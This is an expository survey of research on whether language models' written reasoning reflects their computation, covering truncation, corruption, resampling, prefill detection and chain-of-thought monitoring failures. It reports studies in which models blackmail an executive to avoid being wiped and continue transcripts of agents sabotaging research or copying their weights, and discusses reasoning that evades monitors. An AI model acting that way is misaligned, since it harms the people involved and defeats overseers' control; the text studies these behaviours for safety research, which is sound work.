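The text still determines these vectors. According to *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), the model computes each one deterministically from the state before it, so editing the question changes them all. But nobody can correct an intermediate step by rewriting words. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) adds that the vectors have no inherent reading as text, which worries safety researchers.

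Access to activations lets researchers intervene on the vectors but doesn't make them easy to interpret. Aswal and colleagues used Coconut and CODI to train versions of GPT-2, a small older model, on two tasks. Removing the vector steps reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems from 36% to 8% for Coconut and from 42% to 26% for CODI, but didn't noticeably change either model's accuracy on a task that required following links in a graph. Copying the vectors from one arithmetic problem into a run on another moved the output strongly towards the first problem's answer, so the vectors carried the calculation in the arithmetic task.

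Earlier work found that values decoded from CODI's vectors matched intermediate results, and interpreted the vectors as a kind of hidden scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues found more such matches in a control model that didn't pass vectors from step to step. They conclude that a readable pattern is evidence of how the model reasons only if it is absent from comparable controls and changing it changes the answer.

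In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its commercial model Astra with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor, according to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). A TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique "recurrent depth". The term usually means running the same layers several times before choosing a token, which doesn't necessarily involve passing vectors between reasoning steps. If Astra still writes its intermediate results in words, an editor can still change them, but more of the computation happens between one word and the next.

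## Measuring what a written reasoning step does

When a model writes out its intermediate results, an investigator can change one and see whether the answer changes. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the step. Since 2023, researchers have developed several tests to find out which steps matter.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised tests that much later work builds on. Each test targeted one way written reasoning could mislead a reader. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging about four sentences each.

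The model may have settled on its answer before writing its reasoning, which then only justified it. Lanham and colleagues tested this in two ways. They cut the chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If a four-sentence chain gives the same answer after its first sentence as after its last, the other three made no difference. They also had another model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the first model continue from there. In one example, this showed that the answer depended on a written figure. The question said that 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the whole population own at least four. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

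Reasoning might also help in ways that have nothing to do with its plain meaning. The choice of words could carry hidden information, so Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. The extra tokens might also give the model more room to compute, but rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy.

The reasoning mattered much more on some tests than on others. It changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. On seven of the eight benchmarks, it changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one, presumably because the larger model could answer more questions without it. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning, so they could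 rule out particular failures but couldn't show that a chain of thought was faithful.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) applies the early-answer test to two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, and adds probes. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, both the forced answers and the probes often gave the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before a monitor could predict it from the text. On harder science questions, the answer emerged more gradually, and the monitor's ability to predict it improved at a similar pace.

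The effect of inserted mistakes also depends on difficulty. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted steps in more than 7,000 correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B and let the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the mathematics problems and inserted false statements in the others, so they also swapped the two kinds of mistake. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on grade-school mathematics, while changed numbers did so in 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Difficulty therefore mattered far more than the kind of mistake. A model trained specifically to reason carried fewer of the errors through to its answers.

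These rates describe how a model behaves on a kind of task. To debug one wrong solution, an investigator needs to know which of its sentences mattered.

### Resampling from a sentence

Asking a model for an immediate answer can miss the most important sentence in its solution. Bogdan and colleagues give the example of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no zero in front. In sentence 13, the model starts to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19. If an investigator asks for an answer right after sentence 13, the model still gets it wrong, so the sentence seems to have no effect. If the model continues from there instead, its accuracy rises sharply.

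Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning. To measure a sentence *S*, they keep everything before it and have the model write the rest 100 times, each time with a new sentence *T* in place of *S*. They do the same with *S* left in. Some of the new sentences mean almost the same as *S*, so a second model, which turns sentences into vectors, scores how similar they are, and the researchers set aside the reruns whose new sentence is too close. They then compare the final answers:

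importance(*S*) = *D*ₖₗ[ *p*(*A*′ | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ]

*A* is the answer when *S* is present, *A*′ is the answer after resampling, and *T* ≉ *S* means that the new sentence differs in meaning. *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *P* is from another, *Q*:

*D*ₖₗ[ *P* ‖ *Q* ] = Σ *P*(*a*) ln( *P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*) )

The sum runs over all possible answers *a*. If the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the sentence makes no difference, the importance is zero. The importance is never negative, so an investigator has to look at the accuracy to tell whether a sentence helped or hurt.

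Bogdan and colleagues applied this to ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They sorted the sentences into eight kinds. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had the highest importance. Calculations had little importance, although they were the most common kind and had seemed the most important when the researchers forced the model to answer early. This is probably because a calculation follows almost automatically once the model has decided, for example, to convert a number to decimal. The pattern was similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

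Evidence from inside the model partly supported these results. Some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Switching off 512 of these heads cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads in the same layers cut it to 37%. But the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its measured effect on later sentences, so attention is at best a rough guide to importance.

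Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Covering all 144 sentences of an average solution requires 14,400 reruns. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes resampling for this, and adds that regenerating all the later text doesn't show how a sentence affected the particular sentences that followed it in the original.

The low scores of calculations suggest that the measure can miss arithmetic errors. In the multiplication example, if the model writes "37 × 48 = 1,766" in every rerun, there is no alternative to compare it with, so the faulty line gets no meaningful score. If most reruns instead give the correct 1,776, the model that judges similarity would probably treat the two equations as the same sentence, since they differ by one digit. The filter would then discard the reruns that reveal the mistake. Bogdan and colleagues also define a version without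 the filter, which would catch it. The filtered measure is better suited to finding bad decisions than arithmetic errors.

### When a removed idea comes back

Deleting a single step often changes very little. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the remaining steps. A reasoning model may also write the deleted idea again a few sentences later, so the deletion only delays it.

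Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing an idea each time it returns. They resample from the target sentence and find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that point, and they repeat this until no close match appears. The idea's *resilience* is the number of times it returns. Suppose a researcher removes a threat at sentence 12 and it returns at sentence 19, then removes it again and it returns at sentence 31. If it doesn't return after the third removal, its resilience is 2.

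They can then measure importance using only the reruns in which the idea never returns:

importance⁺⁺(*S*ᵢ) = *D*ₖₗ[ *p*(*A*′ | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for every *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ]

Here *S*ᵢ is the sentence at position *i*, and the condition covers every later sentence *T*ⱼ as well as its immediate replacement.

Macar and colleagues tried this on a scenario that Anthropic researchers designed. A model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. The team took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and ran 100 rollouts for every sentence. They sorted the replies into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

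Self-preservation statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect on the decision. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind of sentence, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a shift of roughly two to four percentage points produces a value of that size. Adding such statements made almost no difference either. Plans, such as writing to Kyle about the affair, were harder to remove and mattered more. On the simpler measure, which ignores whether an idea returns, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important.

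The result for plans is less surprising than it seems, because a rerun in which the model never plans to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat. Keeping only those reruns therefore almost guarantees a difference. If self-preservation statements tended to occur alongside blackmail, this selection would probably exaggerate their importance too, so the near-zero figure for them is more convincing.

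However, removing the statements doesn't remove the motive, because Alex's instructions still tell it to consider how its situation affects its ability to pursue its goals, and the emails still describe the coming wipe. Macar and colleagues treat the finding as a null result, and accept that a model's internal states may differ from what it writes. The experiment shows that the written statements of a will to survive weren't driving the decision, but not whether the model's activations represented such a goal.

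### Words the model would not have written

The source of the replacement text also matters. Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. Many earlier experiments, including those of Lanham and colleagues, inserted text from outside the model.

To compare off-policy and on-policy sentences, Macar and colleagues tried to turn models away from blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another by inserting a sentence into their reasoning, such as one that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested a pause. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model's reasoning or the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model write a batch of possible next sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended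 meaning.

Off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences changed it much more, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. They still had the larger effect when the researchers inserted sentences at random positions instead of important ones. To measure the model's immediate reaction, the researchers compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. The table gives the share of insertions with no visible effect, both here and in a further test on mathematics problems.

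| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

These immediate reactions are weak evidence on their own, and the difference in final decisions is better evidence. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan 64.7% of the time and resampled ones 67.4%. Most of the gap in the table comes from cases in which the model responded to a resampled sentence but kept its plan.

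In conference slides, Macar and colleagues explain that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites the inserted sentence as if it were irrelevant or written by someone else. A resampled sentence carries no hidden intention, because the text determines the activations. Its advantage must therefore come from its words and how they fit the preceding text. A familiar style isn't enough, since sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones. Choosing likely words isn't enough either, since an AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities wrote less effective sentences than resampling produced.

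Resampled sentences may have an advantage partly because they respond to a specific point. In one trace, the model considered whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" addressed that idea, and the model dropped it for another plan. The handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could have followed almost anything, and the model went on discussing Kyle's keycard after it. A human editor who responded to the exact point might do nearly as well as resampling, but the experiment didn't test that.

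The pattern of immediate reactions reversed in mathematics. Handwritten sentences had no effect in only 9.2% of cases, against 32.3% for resampled ones, and they changed the plan more often, 64.7% of the time against 55.1%. However, the average effect on a scale from 0 to 5 was slightly larger for resampled sentences, at 3.84 against 3.49. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on context than a change of strategy does. A resampled "let me check that" may also be so routine in a mathematical solution that it often doesn't change the reasoning. The blackmail result therefore doesn't justify a general rule that on-policy edits work better.

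In the multiplication example, replacing 1,766 with 1,776 is on-policy if the model writes 1,776 in most reruns, because it could easily have produced that text itself. If the model writes 1,766 every time, the same correction is off-policy, even though 1,776 is correct.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, looked inside a model to see how an edit can hide the influence of a step. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in stages. For 111 + 435, the stages were 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. They changed a digit in one stage, for example turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match. The result of the second addition did so only 21.1% of the time, which suggests that the model hardly used the written number.

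They then repeated the edit while forcing the model to use attention patterns recorded on unedited problems, and the result followed the edited digit 73.3% of the time. Attention patterns from other edited problems gave only 14.7%, so freezing the attention doesn't by itself explain the increase. The model apparently relies on the written number in normal runs but shifts its attention elsewhere when an edit makes the number wrong. A plain text edit would therefore understate how much the original step mattered. Forcing attention also puts the model in an unusual state, so 73.3% may not be the true rate for unedited reasoning either.

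Text edits can also exaggerate how much a model relies on a written step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had small models follow chains of two to six facts about invented names and write down each name along the way. They replaced one written name with another, either in the text or by patching in activations from a run where the model had written the replacement. Qwen3-4B's final answer changed to the one the new name implied in 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of patches. They conclude that text edits overstate the model's reliance on the step, since a model may use the edited text in a way it didn't use the original.

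Another explanation is that the patches were incomplete. They replaced the activations at only one layer, so later positions could still get the original name from the layers below. Even patching the relevant fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time. The two methods also test slightly different things. A text edit measures the effect of putting different words in the transcript, which is what an editor wants to know before making a repair. It is a less reliable measure of how the original words produced the original answer, and an off-policy edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that the original step had no effect on the answer.

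### Following a hint that the reasoning never mentions

Some causes never appear in the reasoning, so there is no sentence to remove. Macar and colleagues tested whether resampling can still trace one, using a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters:

1. They asked it MMLU questions 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as the professor's remark in favour of B, and 100 times without the hint.
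2. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely.
3. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
4. They moved the first sentence of that chain into a prompt that had the same question but no hint, and let the model finish 100 times.
5. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end, recording how often the model gave the hinted answer.

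The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Across all the chains of thought they collected, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. On their account, the model reasons towards an answer rather than inventing a false argument for one it has already chosen, but the hint biases many small choices on the way, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider.

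The hint was no longer in the prompt when the model finished these answers, so whatever pushed it towards the hinted answer had to be in the transplanted words. An unstated cause can therefore leave a measurable trace in the text. Deleting a hint halfway through an answer may not correct the answer, because the reasoning already written still favours the hinted one. An editor would have to resample from a point before the reasoning began to drift.

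But an investigator who didn't already suspect the professor's remark couldn't tell from the drift towards B what caused it. Macar and colleagues chose chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer, and a chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably show a similar rise as more of it was moved. The evidence that the hint matters comes from the first step, where the two sets of runs differed only in the hint.

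Nor does the hint have to be responsible in every chosen case. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, explain that such experiments support claims about a set of runs, but not about a single one. They calculate the smallest share of answers that a cause must have influenced:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Here *p*₁ is how often the model gives the answer with the cause present, and *p*₀ is how often it does so without it. If a hint raises the rate of answer B from 20% to 30%, *R* is one third. The hint must have influenced at least a third of the B answers, but it may not have influenced the rest. The experiment doesn't show which answers the hint influenced.

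Bürger and colleagues also show that a model's written reasoning can omit an influence on its answer even when the model needs that reasoning. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, among correct answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without reasoning first, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. They point out that a model can need reasoning for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while another factor affects the answer separately in a single pass. The factor can also bias the reasoning throughout, as the hint seems to have done.

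The transplants don't show which activations let the professor's remark influence the choice of a particular sentence, or whether the model represented the hinted answer from the beginning. They also don't measure any direct effect of the hint on the final answer, because the prompt no longer contained the hint. Comparing the same partial reasoning with and without the hint in the prompt could measure that effect. Finding the components responsible would require studying the activations.

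Macar and colleagues used a related method to study a bias with more practical consequences. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, and varied only the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They focused on eight résumés for which the answers varied, and generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and name. They resampled once for every sentence, then grouped similar sentences to see how the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind. This removes misleading correlations. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always comes before a "no", but it has hardly any effect because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer.

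The reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by up to 7.5 percentage points. On one résumé, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Most effects were smaller, and similar remarks sometimes had opposite effects. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance by 2.7 points on one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about one point on four others.

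The model's reasoning differed between Black women and white men in ways that matched the bias in its decisions, though the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate statistical analysis, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Because that analysis didn't use resampling, it is stronger evidence that the wording and the bias are associated than that the wording causes the bias.

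## How models react to words they did not write

An investigator who rewrites a line of a model's reasoning usually wants to know what the model would have done if it had written that line itself. The model's activations depend only on the text, so the same words in the same place have the same effect whoever typed them. But the text can contain clues about who wrote it. Labels mark each message as the user's or the model's, the style may be unfamiliar, and the content may be something the model would rarely write. If the model reacts to these clues, the experiment partly measures that reaction.

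### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied the effect of the labels by putting one mistake in two places. In the simplest case, the user asks for 1 + 1, Tsui prefills the model's reply with "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

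blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in the model's turn) / *P*(correct | error in the user's message)

Here *P* is the share of questions the model ends up answering correctly. A model that recovers equally well in both versions scores 0, and one that recovers only from the user's mistakes scores 1.

Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted mistakes, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had made. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models. The table gives the open models' average share of right answers, including in a third version where Tsui added "Wait" after the mistake in the model's turn.

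| Questions | Error in the model's turn | Same, with "Wait" added | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although the word contains no information about what is wrong. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These figures cover only replies that contained a mistake. A word that signals doubt could also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites earlier work in which attempts at self-correction did this.

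Authorship may not be the cause of the gap. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model also gets a fresh turn, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two effects. A model whose turn already contains a complete answer may stop there, as most answers in its training data do. In typical chat training datasets, at least half of the examples contain no words like "Wait" or "However". Two datasets of reasoning traces have medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these traces, the blind spot shrank by 76%.

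Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models by subtracting the average activations for user mistakes from those for the model's own. The result is a direction that represents whose turn it is. Steering Llama 3.1 8B away from the "own turn" end raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, still far below the 65.2% it reached when the mistake was the user's. Steering with a random vector of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

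### What the comparison can diagnose

Suppose a model corrects "37 × 48 = 1,766" in a user's message but builds on the same line in its own turn. It can apparently work out the product, so the problem is that it didn't check. If it misses the error in both places, it may lack the ability or may not be using it. This comparison is an easy first test because it needs no access to activations. It doesn't show that the right product was present in the activations when the model made the mistake, because the model can calculate again in a new turn.

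The 64.5% figure overstates how many real errors the test can explain. Tsui moved three small models' own errors into the user's message, and the models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the kind of question. The models could have caught the errors they corrected, but the test doesn't show why they missed the rest. Planted mistakes are easier to correct, presumably because many of them are in problems the model could have solved.

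Models trained to reason at length have little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B recovered from mistakes in its own turn 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 79.3%. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly despite an error planted in their chain of thought. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), adding "Wait" after an alteration improved recovery by only single-digit percentages in many cases, as expected if the models already check their work. With such models, an unchanged answer after a planted error may mean only that the model caught the error.

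### Rejecting a claim and getting the answer right

A model can also work around a mistake without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or a system memory entry. They used only tasks on which the model had let the claim pass before being told to audit, 30 for each combination of model and subject.

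In 10 of 12 combinations, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to reject the claim explicitly. The best label in each added 23 to 93 percentage points to the rejection rate. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3% on mathematics, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0% to 93.3% on puzzles about ordering. Repetition alone doesn't explain this. For Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning added only 6.7 points, while putting it in plain brackets added 16.7 and labeling it as memory added 53.3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rejected the claim every time under every label.

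The final answers hardly changed, however. The models often recalculated and gave the right answer without commenting on the wrong claim. With 30 tasks per setting, Chen and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect, but the gap between rejecting a claim and answering correctly is clear. A reader of the transcript would see an uncorrected mistake followed by a correct answer, and might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't noticed the mistake or that the mistake didn't matter. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting and correcting errors in older models. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%.

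In another test, the label made a large difference, which is hard to reconcile with this result. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim planted in its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came under another label. The two tests used different tasks and instructions, and instructions clearly matter, since adding one sentence telling the model to trust its memory raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

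### Noticing an insertion

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell when someone else wrote words attributed to them. They used 1,527 trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, because a model may reject harmful insertions for their content without suspecting that it didn't write them. They put each choice to a model in seven wordings and kept only those on which its answer never changed. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 choices remained.

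They then inserted text that argued for the option the model does not prefer, in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** a train of thought that breaks off in mid-sentence, for the model to continue.
- **Start of the answer:** about 25 words of a reply, also unfinished.
- **Earlier reply:** a complete answer in a previous turn, after which the user asks for a final choice.

The researchers measured two reactions. *Detection* means the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of its text was inserted. *Resistance* means its final choice differs from the one the insertion argued for. Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions and never reported one in its own unedited text. The table shows how often one reaction occurred without the other.

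| Insertion | Detected | Detected, but went along with it | Resisted without detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across the eight models in this test, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). On questions about ethics and its own values, Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% on the trivial choices, but its detection fell almost to chance. It treated the inserted text as its own mistake or attributed it to a leading question.

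Resistance is therefore poor evidence that a model has recognized an edit. A model with a stable preference for indie games may return to it whatever it has just read. Wang and colleagues' comparison with insertions arguing *for* the preferred option doesn't settle this. The model could resist those only by abandoning a choice it had made seven times out of seven, so its resistance rate was bound to be low.

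The detection rates understate what the model can detect, because it had to answer immediately. With the strongest prompts, which let the model reason first or described how insertions work, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. A warning at the start of the conversation also raised detection and resistance, but Opus 4.5 then sometimes abandoned positions in text that nobody had edited.

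Models rarely mention tampering unless they are asked about it or warned. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, some with one reply replaced. When asked how likely it was that a given reply had been replaced, Claude Opus 4.6 scored an AUROC of 0.80, while several older GPT models did worse than guessing. Every model mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time when asked only to continue the conversation.

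### What gives an insertion away

Some apparent self-recognition comes from details of the experiment, most clearly the style of the inserted text. When another model rephrased the insertions without changing their argument, Opus 4.5's odds of detecting them rose almost fivefold, but its resistance to them hardly changed. Opus 4.5 had written the original insertions, so a model can mistake its own prose for someone else's when it wrote that prose on instruction.

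A task's outcome can also affect whether a model claims the work. Wang and colleagues showed models complete records of coding tasks and asked who had done the work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim successful work. After reading a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. An investigator who compared a model's failed runs with another model's successes would learn little about whether the model recognizes its own work.

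Formatting can leave traces that the investigator never sees. The software that Wang and colleagues used to reload transcripts had added tags to messages from GPT-5.2. The tags didn't appear in the ordinary viewer, but they reached the model being tested, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for saying it hadn't written the text. Removing them changed its attributions on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. In the test of inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 mostly cited a visible marker around the reasoning, which it rarely produces for casual questions. Like Claude's account of how it adds two numbers, these explanations may not give the real cause, but an investigator can use them to decide which details to check.

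### Signs of recognition inside the model

A model can react to unfamiliar text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about the next token, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Five chat models each read replies to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some by the other four. Every model had lower entropy on its own replies than on anyone else's. The gap was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. The version of Llama 3.1 70B without chat training showed no such gap.

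Part of the explanation is surprise. A token's surprise, *S*, is −ln *p*, so an unlikely token has a high value. Tokens that a model draws from its own predictions have an average surprise equal to *H*. G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying likelihood to a text and found that the new entropy *H*′ roughly followed

(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*) / *H* + β

A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what comes next. In a chat, β is strongly negative, so tokens that are only as surprising as expected make the model more certain. Steering Llama along the directions that represent surprise changed its entropy in the predicted way, which supports a causal link between surprise and certainty.

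An inserted opening can have this effect even if it is sensible. When asked to "think of a food", a chat model has usually chosen a topic before it writes its first word. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to describe haggis, took the words "Haggis is" from its reply, and used them to begin its answer about a food of its choice. The text that followed had higher entropy than the text after the same words in the reply about haggis. The same words can therefore be on-policy after one prompt and off-policy after another.

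Llama could also report such insertions when asked. To trace the information it used, G. and Lindsey changed the key-value cache, the stored results through which the model attends to earlier text. They let Llama answer the open question with the haggis prefill. After the answer was complete, they replaced the cached keys and values at the user's words with those from the request to describe haggis. In four of the five subject areas tested this way, the probability that Llama reported a prefill fell from at least 56% to below 1%. In the fifth, it fell to 16%. The reverse swap could make Llama report a prefill in an answer that it had chosen freely.

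The information behind the verdict was therefore stored at the user's words, and Llama compared it with the answer only when it had to report. G. and Lindsey interpret the cached information as Llama's intended topic. But the swap also replaces the question, so Llama may then simply be checking whether a reply about haggis fits a request for haggis. An intended topic does help explain why Llama flagged the prefill before the swap, since haggis is a valid answer to the original open question.

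Llama's report didn't depend on surprise. It stayed the same when G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy, and the remaining part had the full effect. So a model may be reacting to an insertion even if it doesn't report one when asked. The experiment used one model and very simple prompts, and it's unknown how far the result applies to long reasoning or agents.

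### How far better controls help

Resampling, the remedy that Macar and colleagues favour, works well against stylistic clues. Wang and colleagues tested a weaker version, in which Opus 4.5 wrote the insertions after being given five of its ordinary replies to imitate. Detection fell from 34%, 35% and 9% in the three positions to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resampling should do better, because a resampled sentence is about as probable as the model's ordinary output, unless the investigator selects one that appeared only once in several hundred attempts.

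Matched controls help when resampling can't supply the text. To test a handwritten false step, an investigator can also insert a handwritten true one in the same place and compare the outcomes. The effects of the unfamiliar style should then largely cancel out, but not completely if the model is more likely to detect one insertion than the other. For example, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected an insertion were about 1.7 times as high when the text argued against its preference as when it argued for it.

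Neither method removes the effect of the labels. A resampled mistake is still in the model's own turn, where a model without long reasoning tends not to correct it. That is the right place to study how the model handles its own mistakes, but the result doesn't carry over to the same words in a user's message. An investigator who changes both the wording and the speaker therefore can't tell which one mattered. Resampling also doesn't make the 64.5% blind spot a good estimate for ordinary use, because Tsui measured it on planted errors, and the models' own errors gave much lower figures.

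The problem is worst for behaviour that a model almost never shows unprompted. Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an AI agent had begun to sabotage research or copy its own weights, and let them take the next step. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct about 94% of the time, against about 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of such transcripts. There is no resampled version to compare, because the models don't produce such transcripts themselves. For the same reason, nobody knows how often Opus 4.5 would disown its own misconduct. Newer models may score better because they are better behaved or because they more often recognize that the misconduct isn't theirs, and nobody can tell which from these transcripts.

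## Repairing agents by rewinding and rewriting their messages

A developer whose agent has failed a task may not care whether the agent notices an edit, as long as it then completes the task. Agents often work in teams that exchange dozens of messages while they search the web and run code, and one bad instruction can spoil all the work after it. To repair such a run, the developer needs *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the agents' state at each step. The developer returns to the checkpoint before a suspected mistake, changes a message or a plan, and lets the agents continue.

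If the new run succeeds, the developer has a correction, but it is harder to tell whether they have also found the cause of the failure.

### Debugging by hand

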